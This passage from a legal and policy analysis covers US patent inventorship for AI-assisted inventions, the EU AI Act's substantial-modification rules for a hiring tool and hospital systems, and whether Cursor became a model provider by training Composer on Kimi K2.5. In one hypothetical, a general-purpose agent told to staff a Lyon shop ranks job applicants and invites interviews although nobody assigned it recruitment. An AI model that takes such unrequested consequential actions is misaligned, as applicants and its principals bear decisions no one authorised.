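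Courts use the Pannu factors to decide which of several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person and can't be a joint inventor, so the factors don't apply when one person works with AI. The USPTO now classes AI with laboratory equipment, software and research databases. If several people use AI together, the factors still apply among them.

This points to a real flaw in the 2024 test. A joint inventor can qualify by conceiving part of an invention because human colleagues conceived the rest. Someone working alone with a model has no such colleagues. By letting that person qualify with a significant part, the USPTO had in effect treated the AI as an unnamed co-inventor.

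A lone inventor now has to meet the ordinary standard of conception, which the Federal Circuit defines as forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor must know every element of the claim clearly enough that a person of ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experiment. A general goal or research plan is not enough. Courts test for conception by asking whether the inventor could describe the invention in detail.

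The leading case, *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), concerned the HIV drug AZT. Government scientists had run tests showing that the drug was active against the virus, and a competitor argued that they were joint inventors. The court held that, for most of the patents, Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had conceived the invention before the results came back.

### When the key idea came from the model

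Suppose Ruth had worked without Morgan, so the joint-inventor factors don't apply, and she wants to patent the transaxle in claim 1. She asked the AI for a design, read its answer and understood it. Under the 2024 test, she would not be the inventor. Under the 2025 rule, whether she is the inventor depends on whether a person can conceive an invention by reading about it.

Some lawyers think she might qualify as an inventor. She now knows every element of the claim and can describe the transaxle precisely. The USPTO also quoted an older ruling that inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others", and added that AI systems can generate ideas and still be tools. Barnes & Thornburg, in *USPTO Director Revamps Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions*, interprets the rule as covering a person who understands and can describe an invention, even if AI assembled it first. Uribe, in *USPTO Issues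 Revised 2025 Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, also thinks a person might qualify by describing an invention whose critical parts came from AI.

The older cases are hard to reconcile with this. The USPTO cites Samuel Morse, who kept his right to the telegraph patent although he had taken information and advice from scientists, but none of those scientists had given him a finished telegraph. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), Honeywell's engineers had reproduced and understood a chemical process that Russian researchers had worked out, and the Federal Circuit held that this was not conception. The USPTO cited that case in 2024 but left it out in 2025.

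One possible reply is that the Russian researchers were people with a prior claim to the invention, whereas Puerto5 has none, so if Ruth is not the inventor, nobody is. But the definition of conception concerns what happened in the applicant's mind, and Ruth had only a goal in mind until the schematic arrived. The USPTO applies a similar rule to new plant varieties, including those that people develop with AI. An applicant must have contributed to creating the plant, and not just have noticed that it was unique and propagated it. Plant patents have their own statute, so this is only suggestive. A court that followed precedent would probably rule against Ruth.

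She would still have a good chance of getting the patent, because examiners presume that the people named as inventors on the application are the true inventors. The 2025 instructions tell examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor, but omit the 2024 instruction to reject claims when the evidence shows no significant human contribution. The new guidance is two pages long and has no worked examples. The USPTO's web page *Artificial intelligence resources* lists the transaxle example in an archive of material that is no longer current. Rich and Borella expect examiners to read the same precedents more flexibly and grant more patents.

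Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) suggests that model developers are now more likely to count as toolmakers than as co-inventors. But if AI specialists work with chemists on a particular drug, the law firm would still check whether any of the specialists is an inventor.

### Whether the threshold was worth keeping

In 2024 the USPTO defended its threshold by arguing that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity. A patent is a temporary monopoly that the public accepts in exchange for inventions it might not otherwise get. The agency warned that if companies could patent whatever their models produced, they could monopolize ideas that took no human ingenuity and hinder later inventors.

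This argument is strongest where having the idea is the expensive part. But much of the cost of a new drug comes later, in trials, and a company may want a patent before paying for them, whether a person or an AI thought of the molecule. If it can't get one, it may keep its work secret, which defeats another purpose of patents: making public how inventions work. Lawyers already advise clients to consider secrecy when it's unclear whether an invention has a human inventor.

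Other critics thought the test could not do what it was meant to do. The USPTO had conceded that there was no bright line between significant and insignificant contributions. Summerfield and Valente (2024), in *New U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Inventions*, found that the test gave lawyers little certainty beyond what existing rulings provided. Filewrapper's *USPTO's 2025 Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* reports the objection that examiners could not know what AI had done unless applicants told them. Applicants had a duty to disclose evidence that a named inventor's supposed contribution had come from AI, but the USPTO expected they would rarely need to submit anything. An applicant could meet the threshold by signing the usual oath without disclosing the prompts.

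The objection about assertion is good, but it applies at least as strongly to the replacement test. An examiner can't see what was in an inventor's mind on a given day, and an inventor can learn from a model's written output how to describe the invention in exactly the detail that courts ask for. The USPTO has returned to a more coherent legal test, but it no longer asks applicants how much of the work was theirs.

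### What a court might do

None of this guidance binds judges. No court had ruled on the tool approach as of mid-November 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), which summarises an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody.

The closest court decision involves only human inventors. Fortress Iron, a maker of fences and railings, had developed cable railing panels with help from two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, who suggested changes to the tensioning mechanism. Its patents named neither man. After suing a competitor, Digger Specialties, the company conceded that both were co-inventors. It found Lin and added him, but Huang had left his job years earlier and nobody could trace him. A court can correct a list of inventors only after notice to everyone concerned, so Huang could not be added. On 2 April 2026 the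 Federal Circuit held the patents invalid.

Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) warns that patents on AI-assisted work could run into the same rule. If a model conceived the subject of a claim, there is no missing person for the owner to add as an inventor. Nixon Peabody suggests that one such claim could invalidate a whole patent, including the claims that people did invent. That is a prediction, and the facts would differ from those in Fortress Iron, which had left out a man whose contribution it admitted. A court might strike down only the claim that no person had invented.

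The burden of proof favours patent owners. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) points out that a challenger must show by clear and convincing evidence that a patent names the wrong inventors, and a record with too little evidence to show who conceived an invention can't show that a named inventor did not. But in a lawsuit the other side can demand documents, including prompts. In Nixon Peabody's example, an instruction to find the genes that meet stated criteria in particular patients' data helps show that the AI was carrying out a person's idea. A request for any possible therapy in a large set of cancer data shows only a goal, so the owner would need proof of creative selection or testing afterwards.

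IPWatchdog adds that an engineer who picks one of many AI-generated designs can best show that she understood the invention by explaining why the others would not work. Companies tend to throw the rejected designs away.

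## A hiring tool changed after sale under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns responsibility for a high-risk AI system based on how much it has changed from the version its provider assessed before sale, whereas patent and copyright offices consider what a person added to the thing they want to protect. Anyone who changes the system too much takes over the provider's duties, even if the change took only an afternoon.

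Schnurr, who studied these rules for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to screen job applications. The vendor has put the tool through a conformity assessment for one purpose, ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a set list of skills. Later the retailer's HR department uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, based on performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or test it. HR also adds a feature that analyses video recordings from applicants and recommends who would suit the job.

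Recruitment software like this is high-risk because it appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The vendor starts out as the provider and has most of the duties. The retailer starts out as a deployer, which must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, and tell applicants and workers about it.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, provides the full text on its page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems, including hiring tools, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The omnibus did not change the definition of a substantial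 modification.

### How the retailer becomes the provider

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after it has gone on the market or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

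Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. These rules apply to the retailer even though it doesn't sell software.

The retailer's changes probably meet both triggers. Annex III lists recruitment and promotion decisions as separate uses, and Schnurr thinks a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The HR data and the video feature could also make the tool less accurate, or less fair to some groups, than the vendor's tests showed. Either trigger would be enough, unless the vendor's assessment had already covered the change.

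The video feature might be illegal anyway. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines on the ban extend it to job applicants. If the feature scored applicants on how enthusiastic they looked, no new assessment could make it lawful. A feature that only compared the content of their answers with the job description would not be banned, though the tool would still be high-risk.

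### What each party then has to do

The European Commission lists a provider's duties in its questions and answers on the Act. Before using the changed tool, the retailer would have to:

- manage its risks and check the quality of the data behind it;
- write technical documentation and make sure that the tool keeps logs;
- provide for human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark;
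- register the tool in an EU database.

Afterwards the employer would have to run a quality management system, keep the documentation for ten years, monitor the tool and correct any faults. It would also keep its duties as a deployer. Providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body, so the employer would be assessing changes made by its own HR department.

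The vendor is no longer the provider of the retailer's version, but it remains the provider of the tool it sells to everyone else. It must still help the retailer. Under the amended provision, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant. The omnibus added these details and made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. For a large company, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

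A provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The hiring vendor can hardly use this exemption, because its tool was high-risk from the start.

Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't seem to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change. The vendor might keep sending updates without knowing that it is no longer the system's provider.

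### Where the two triggers come from

The AI Act's definition draws on the same product-safety rules as the Blue Guide. Under the guide's 2022 edition, a changed product counts as new only if it meets three criteria.

| Blue Guide criterion | Closest equivalent in the AI Act | The retailer's tool |
|---|---|---|
| The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee | The provider did not foresee or plan the change; the intended purpose has changed | The vendor assessed neither promotions nor video |
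| The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased | The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements | Nobody knows how accurate or fair the tool is with the new data |
| Someone makes the product available or puts it into service | A new assessment is due whether the system is passed on or stays with its deployer | The retailer uses the tool itself |

The AI Act is stricter because an unforeseen change needs to meet only one of its two triggers. A new purpose is enough, even if it's no riskier than the old one. Read literally, "affects" also covers improvements, so retraining that made the tool fairer could count.

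*Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, is worded even more broadly. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of operating system as an example. Recitals help judges interpret a law but can't override its articles. If regulators took this one literally, a great many ordinary software updates would need a new assessment. The Blue Guide is less strict. It treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

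It also limits the work, since a firm that has modified a product doesn't have to repeat tests on the parts the change didn't affect. This could save the retailer a lot of effort, but only if the vendor hands over the original test results.

### Changes that might or might not count

In one of Schnurr's harder variations on the example, the retailer adds no data or features but uses the tool for all its vacancies, from shop assistant to finance director. This is still recruitment, and he considers it unsettled when an expansion within a single listed use becomes a substantial modification. The wording of Article 3(23) favours counting this expansion as substantial, because it refers to the purpose the vendor assessed, which was entry-level jobs, and not to the broader category in Annex III.

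In another case, HR retrains the model regularly on the latest twelve months of applications. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, but the tool's performance may change for some demographic groups more than others. Suppose it shortlisted 30% of men and 29% of women before retraining, and 31% of men and 24% of women afterwards. Whether this is a substantial modification depends mostly on what the vendor planned. Article 43(4) exempts changes in systems that continue to learn after sale, if the vendor determined the changes in advance and documented them. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic, so retraining that HR starts by hand may fall outside the exemption. It could still be a change that the vendor foresaw or planned under the main definition. If the vendor's documentation allowed yearly retraining as long as the gap between men and women stayed under three percentage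 points, this round would have gone beyond the plan, because the gap grew to seven.

HR might also change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings screen. This leaves the code and training data unchanged but may change the risks. For example, a heavy weight on unbroken employment would push down applicants who had taken parental leave. The vendor built the screen for customers to use, but it may not have tested every combination of settings. The fairest reading is probably that the settings it tested are foreseen and the others are not. A vendor can keep customers within the tested settings by limiting how far they can move each weight.

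Finally, the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one that makes its predictions significantly more or less accurate. The vendor is already the provider, so the only issue is whether it has to assess the tool again. Schnurr leaves this open because it depends on whether the vendor planned for the swap in the first assessment. AI companies release new models every few months, so a vendor that hadn't planned for them could have to reassess the tool repeatedly. If the retailer made the same swap, it could become the provider.

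The amount of work or computing behind a change doesn't matter in any of these cases, whereas compute does matter under the one-third rule for general-purpose models. A retailer could therefore become the provider by changing one setting, while a vendor's customer could retrain the model every month and remain a deployer.

### How the first assessment divides the work

Because the first assessment is the baseline, the vendor has a lot of control over who must do the next one. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice. Suppose the vendor has 50 customers who will all want to use the tool for promotions. If it assesses the tool only for entry-level recruitment, each customer becomes a provider when it starts using the tool for promotions, and must assess a system it did not build. If the vendor includes promotions from the beginning, it does the work once and its customers remain deployers.

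The broad assessment is cheaper overall because the vendor already has the training data and the engineers. But the vendor pays for it and stays responsible for more uses, so it may well charge more or refuse to do it. A narrow assessment saves the vendor money but leaves customers to notice when their changes to the tool have made them responsible for it. Some customers will miss this, and others will have a reason not to check.

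A vendor can't just broaden the tool's stated purpose, because the tool has to meet the high-risk requirements for every purpose the assessment covers. But no outside body checks a hiring tool's assessment before sale. If a vendor listed promotion decisions as a purpose without properly testing the tool for them, it would breach its own duties, yet its customers would look like ordinary deployers until an authority asked to see the tests.

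### A system that becomes high-risk through its use

Article 25(1)(c) covers AI systems, including general-purpose ones, that were not high-risk when their providers put them on the market. If someone changes such a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, that person becomes the provider.

In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a chat assistant and uses it to build a recruiting tool. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Although the company has not altered the assistant, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a purpose listed in Annex III. The US Copyright Office would not treat a prompt like this as authorship of the shortlist, but in Europe it could be enough to make the company responsible for certifying the tool.

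It's less clear what happens when the same company buys the assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank the candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills and experience. Similarly, a university's lecturers might use it to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

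The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, unless they profile people. Summarising a transcript seems to be exempt. A table that compares named candidates does part of the selecting, so it is much less clearly exempt, even if a person makes the final choice.

The assistant's maker may also be responsible. The Commission proposed draft guidance in May 2026, which datalawgy describes in the newsletter post *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. According to the post, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses will be taken to intend them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. On this reading, a company that advertises its assistant as good at picking job candidates is already the provider of a high-risk system,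 and a customer who uses it for that has not changed its purpose.

If the maker has effectively excluded high-risk uses, Article 25(2) doesn't require it to hand over documentation, and the recruiting company may have to assess a system whose inner workings it can't examine. However, Article 25(4), which has no similar exemption, requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and help they will provide. Schnurr finds it unclear which rule would take precedence. The omnibus amended both paragraphs but did not settle the question.

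### When an agent chooses the purpose

An AI agent plans and carries out actions using tools such as email and databases. Suppose the manager of a shop in Lyon tells a general-purpose agent to make sure the shop has enough staff for December. The agent finds the inbox for job applications, ranks the applicants and invites five of them to interviews. Specialised software that did this would be high-risk, but nobody decided to use the agent for recruitment.

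Article 25(1)(c) applies to a party that modifies a system's intended purpose, and it's hard to identify such a party here. The manager asked for enough staff, the developer gave the agent the ability to plan, and the retailer's IT department gave it access to the inbox, perhaps for some other reason. Schnurr concludes that the provision is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

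A regulator could find that the retailer changed the agent's purpose when it gave the agent access to the applications. This would at least put the duty on someone who could have prevented the ranking. But companies often connect agents to entire email systems, and this approach would make nearly all of them providers of high-risk systems. In its questions and answers, the European Commission confirms that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models also cover agents, but calls its thinking on the subject preliminary.

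### A planned update that harms other systems

A hospital has bought four AI systems from different vendors, and each has passed its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate when suggesting how much anaesthetic to give. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's predictions to help allocate beds.

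A's vendor then recalibrates A with data from a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this update in advance, so it's probably not a substantial modification. But B's and C's vendors had tested their systems with the old scores. Suppose A used to put an 82-year-old woman's risk of serious complications at 14% and now puts it at 9%, and C treats anything above 10% as high-risk. C will now wait for worse readings before it alerts a nurse about her. C's vendor tested this more relaxed setting on a low-risk group that included nobody like her.

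C has become less reliable, although nobody changed it. A's vendor kept to its plan, B's vendor changed nothing, and the hospital only left the systems connected. The test in Article 3(23) applies to one system at a time, so no one has to reassess the chain.

Other parts of the Act help a little by requiring providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. C's vendor might therefore notice the problem, but perhaps only after several late alarms. A's vendor could do more by warning the hospital before each update, so that the other vendors could check their systems against the new scores. Schnurr wants the Commission to explain who is responsible when the risk comes from a combination of systems.

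### Staying just under the line

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies ways for firms to follow the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, which gives firms a financial reason to avoid it. One of its historical comparisons is with seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that the rules did not cover.

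A firm could try something similar by prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it, but legally this should fail. Suppose the retailer leaves the hiring tool's weights alone and adds a standing instruction to treat the attached file as an employee's record and rank the person for promotion. Article 3(23) refers to changes to the system, not only to the model, and the purpose has changed in any case. Schnurr includes revised standing prompts among the changes that could matter. Prompting is a better way to escape notice, because it takes little effort and leaves little trace. It's also harder to call it a modification if HR staff type the instruction each time, since people normally use such a tool by typing prompts.

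The retailer could also split a large change into several small ones, extending the tool from shop assistants to supervisors one year, store managers the next and head office after that. Or it could have a person approve whatever the tool recommends, and argue that the tool only prepares the decision. Yew and colleagues describe a related tactic, adding a human layer so that a product no longer looks like an autonomous AI system, and note that people tend to rely too much on AI advice.

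Timing may be the most effective way to avoid the high-risk rules. Under the amended Article 111(2), the rules apply to most high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, this means essentially the same as a substantial modification. A vendor that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, although the ban on emotion recognition would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. For other older tools, a substantial modification decides whether anybody has these duties, as well as who has them. Such a tool may never have had a conformity assessment, so it's hard to say which later changes its provider had "foreseen".

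Most of this is prediction. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act so far. The Act's duties for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so no firm can have avoided them yet.

### Proposals for a clearer line

Schnurr proposes that the Commission publish criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance. These would include new functions that create or increase risks, and significant effects on accuracy, bias or robustness. He also proposes a list of places where changes happen, such as the model, its prompts, the safety filters and the arrangements for human oversight, along with examples of changes that do and do not count. He suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one, though he notes that this would create more work for firms.

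He takes the method from two neighbouring fields. EU guidance on medical devices sorts software changes into significant and non-significant ones, with examples and a flowchart. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, defines a substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. One test in its draft guidance was whether an update made new kinds of attack possible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced the final version, which has 67 practical examples, on 27 July 2026.

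These models would help most with changes such as a new model or a software upgrade. They are less useful for the retailer's problems, because security guidance doesn't cover whether a shortlist has become unfair to women. A hiring tool needs its own measures, such as a maximum difference in accuracy between groups. Schnurr supports numerical limits where they are feasible, as long as they don't favour a particular technology. He also wants to exempt routine updates from the rules, so that firms aren't afraid to improve their systems. That is reasonable, but vendors would want it too, and CERRE's research series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

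The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. They were still in preparation in June 2026 and do not appear to have come out since. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the May draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and even that guidance was due by 2 February. Technical standards are late as well. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, shows that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had just appeared and that the others were still in development.

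## A coding model built on another company's model

For general-purpose models, unlike high-risk systems, the European Commission judges whether a modifier has become a provider mainly by how much computing the modification used. In March 2026 the software company Cursor released a coding model that far exceeded the Commission's threshold, without mentioning the Chinese model it was built on.

### How users found Kimi inside Composer

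Cursor sells a programming tool in which AI agents read, write and run code. On 19 March it launched Composer 2, its new model for those agents, and called it "frontier-level". Within hours a developer known as Fynn had sent the tool's network traffic through a proxy on a local machine and read the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl", as VentureBeat reported. Kimi K2.5 comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets anyone download the weights. "So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL," Fynn wrote, in a post that drew 2.6 million views. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.)

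Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting firm, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

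Later that month the Cursor Research Team openly named Kimi in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large mix of data, most of it code. It then had the model attempt coding tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions, scored each attempt, and adjusted all the weights towards whatever had scored well. On Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' work, Kimi scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, Kimi scored 47.3 and Composer 2 scored 61.7. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual depends on who ran Kimi. Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's setup and 73.0 in Moonshot's own.

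When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it named the base model at once. The new version starts from the same saved copy of Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's additional training accounts for 85% of the compute, according to its product page, *Composer*.

### A third of the original

The AI Act mentions that firms can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't say when they become the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm becomes the provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the compute that trained the original as an indicator of such a change.

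The Commission measures a modification against the original model's compute, so a firm can become a provider after doing just over a quarter of the finished model's computing. A majority test would set the threshold three times as high, because the modification would have to use more compute than the original model did.

Robinson put Cursor's share of the total training at about 75%. The ratio of Cursor's training to Kimi's is therefore about 3, nine times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5, the ratio is 85/15, or about 5.7, which is 17 times the threshold. Robinson was answering the charge that Composer was just Kimi under another name, but a larger Cursor share also makes it clearer that Cursor is a provider in the EU.

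The large gains on Cursor's benchmark and on Terminal-Bench support the same conclusion. Cursor would seem to have a weak argument that specialising its model in code stopped it from being general-purpose, because the Commission treats code as a kind of text, and Composer also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web. The Commission does accept that a model can use a lot of compute and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and gives transcription and chess as examples.

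### Estimating Kimi's compute

Moonshot doesn't seem to have published a compute total for Kimi K2.5, but it has published what the Commission's approximation, 6 × P × D, needs. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens and then continued for about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. The model has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. With the 32 billion, the formula gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (The Commission offers the formula for models that use all their weights every time. Putting in all 1.04 trillion here would overstate the work about 32 times.)

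Cursor's percentages then give the rest.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi's share of the total | about 25% | 15% |
| Kimi's compute | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's compute | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Cursor's compute divided by Kimi's | 3 | 5.7 |

These numbers are rough. They leave out the compute Moonshot used for reinforcement learning after pre-training, which would raise every FLOP figure in the table. Cursor has also not explained whether its percentages measure operations, chip-hours or money. If they don't measure operations, the ratios of 3 and 5.7 would change along with the totals. The conclusion that Cursor is over the threshold is much more certain. For Composer 2 to fall below one third, about 89% of the training that Cursor counts as its own would have to be excluded.

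The guidelines' two fixed figures, 3.3 × 10²² and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, are a fallback for a modifier who can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it either, though many summaries present them as the main rule. The higher figure, a third of 10²⁵, applies if the original model has systemic risk, and the lower, a third of 10²³, applies if it doesn't. A firm that spent 10²⁴ FLOP on modifying Kimi K2.5 would have used an estimated 17% of the original's compute, about half of what the main rule requires. Applying the lower fallback figure by mistake would put the same firm at 30 times the threshold.

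### Past 10²⁵ in total

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Kimi K2.5's pre-training alone took a little over half of that. Both versions of Composer are well past the threshold if Cursor's training can be added to Moonshot's.

The compute used to train the original model probably counts toward the new model's total. Under an annex to the guidelines, developers who build on existing weights, for instance by starting a training run from them as Cursor did, must include the compute that produced those weights. The main text is less clear, since its passage on modifiers and systemic risk discusses only those who start from a model already classed as having systemic risk. The annex seems the better guide, because the presumption of systemic risk applies to a model and the guidelines have no exemption for models that two firms trained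 in turn. If the estimates are roughly right, the answer doesn't change the result for Composer, because Cursor's own share of the compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations in both versions.

In smaller projects, a contribution threshold could leave nobody clearly responsible for notifying the Commission. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another firm added 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the finished model passes the threshold for systemic risk. But the modifier used only 31% of the original's compute, so it does not count as a provider, and the base developer never trained a model that large.

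A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on existing or planned safeguards. Cursor would have to argue against its own publicity, which reports scores on its benchmark of 61.3 for Composer 2, 58.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It could still say that those scores only measure coding and that its model is ordinary at most other things. The standard also changes over time, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones that exist when it makes its assessment.

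### What the new provider owes

If neither the original model nor the modified one has systemic risk, the new provider's duties are modest, since its paperwork covers only the modification and the data used for it. According to one of the Act's recitals, this paperwork supplements the file that the original provider already keeps. A new provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

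Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk don't have to keep technical documentation if their licences meet the Commission's conditions. If Moonshot qualifies, Cursor would be supplementing official documentation that Moonshot isn't required to have, although Moonshot has published a technical report. Moonshot would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its own training data.

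The duties are much fuller for a model with systemic risk. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including adversarially), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the dangers. A second, practical reason is that a tester can only probe the finished model, because the added training doesn't exist separately from the weights it changed.

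These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. They concern duties under the Act's chapter on models and do not affect who pays for harm. Article 25 applies separately if someone puts Composer into a high-risk system.

### What goes into the count

The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a provider counts nearly all the compute that improved the model's capabilities. For other models, it counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the weights.

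Under the wider meaning, the provider includes the work of generating private synthetic data, even data it threw away. If a model writes 100 practice problems and the team keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Besides experiments that taught only the engineers something, the provider can leave out:

- evaluations and safety tests that don't make the model more capable;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs taught this one;
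- the training of helper models, such as those that score attempts;
- synthetic data that is publicly available.

Some of Cursor's computing may count under the wider meaning but not the narrower one. In reinforcement learning, the model uses a lot of computing to produce attempts, and a separate step uses the scored attempts to change the weights. Cursor also created 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In some of them, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Under the wider meaning, the computing behind the attempts and the tasks appears to count. Under the narrower one, which applies when the base model has no systemic risk, it's doubtful whether producing an attempt "directly" contributes to an update. The answer could put a firm that relies heavily on reinforcement learning above or below one third, but Cursor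 is far enough above to exceed it either way.

Cursor trained much of Composer 2 in low-precision formats that use four or eight bits per number, which is faster on the latest chips. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, and allows compute estimates to be off by up to 30%.

### Repeated changes and hosted fine-tuning

Cursor says that it keeps training Composer on users' sessions and releases improved versions several times a day. Each update uses a tiny fraction of the compute used to train Kimi.

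For a firm that is already a provider, the guidelines treat later development as part of the same model's life, so the firm keeps its documents up to date. They have no rule for a firm that is still below the threshold and approaches it in steps. If a company adds 10% of the original model's compute every quarter, it has added 40% after a year. If each update is treated separately, none reaches the threshold. "The modification" more naturally means everything the company has done to the original, but the Commission hasn't confirmed this reading.

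Adding up one firm's updates would not catch modifications spread across several firms. Suppose three companies modify a model one after another, each using 30% of the original's compute. Together, their modifications use 90% of the original's compute, but none of the three is a provider. The periodic check on accumulated changes that Schnurr suggests for high-risk systems would also miss this unless regulators followed the model from one company to the next.

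When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, a connection to a model on the developer's own servers, it can be unclear who is modifying the model. The customer typically uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the result without holding the weights. In a footnote, the guidelines leave the answer to the facts of each case and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that view, the developer would often be the modifier, so the change would be further development of its own model and there would be no new provider.

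The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor calculated the changes to the weights on its own training machines and sent them to Fireworks, which ran the copies of the model that produced the attempts. Cursor therefore decided what the weights would be, although Moonshot's statement that Cursor reached Kimi through Fireworks' "hosted RL and inference platform" might suggest that it was in the customer's position.

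### When nobody knows the base

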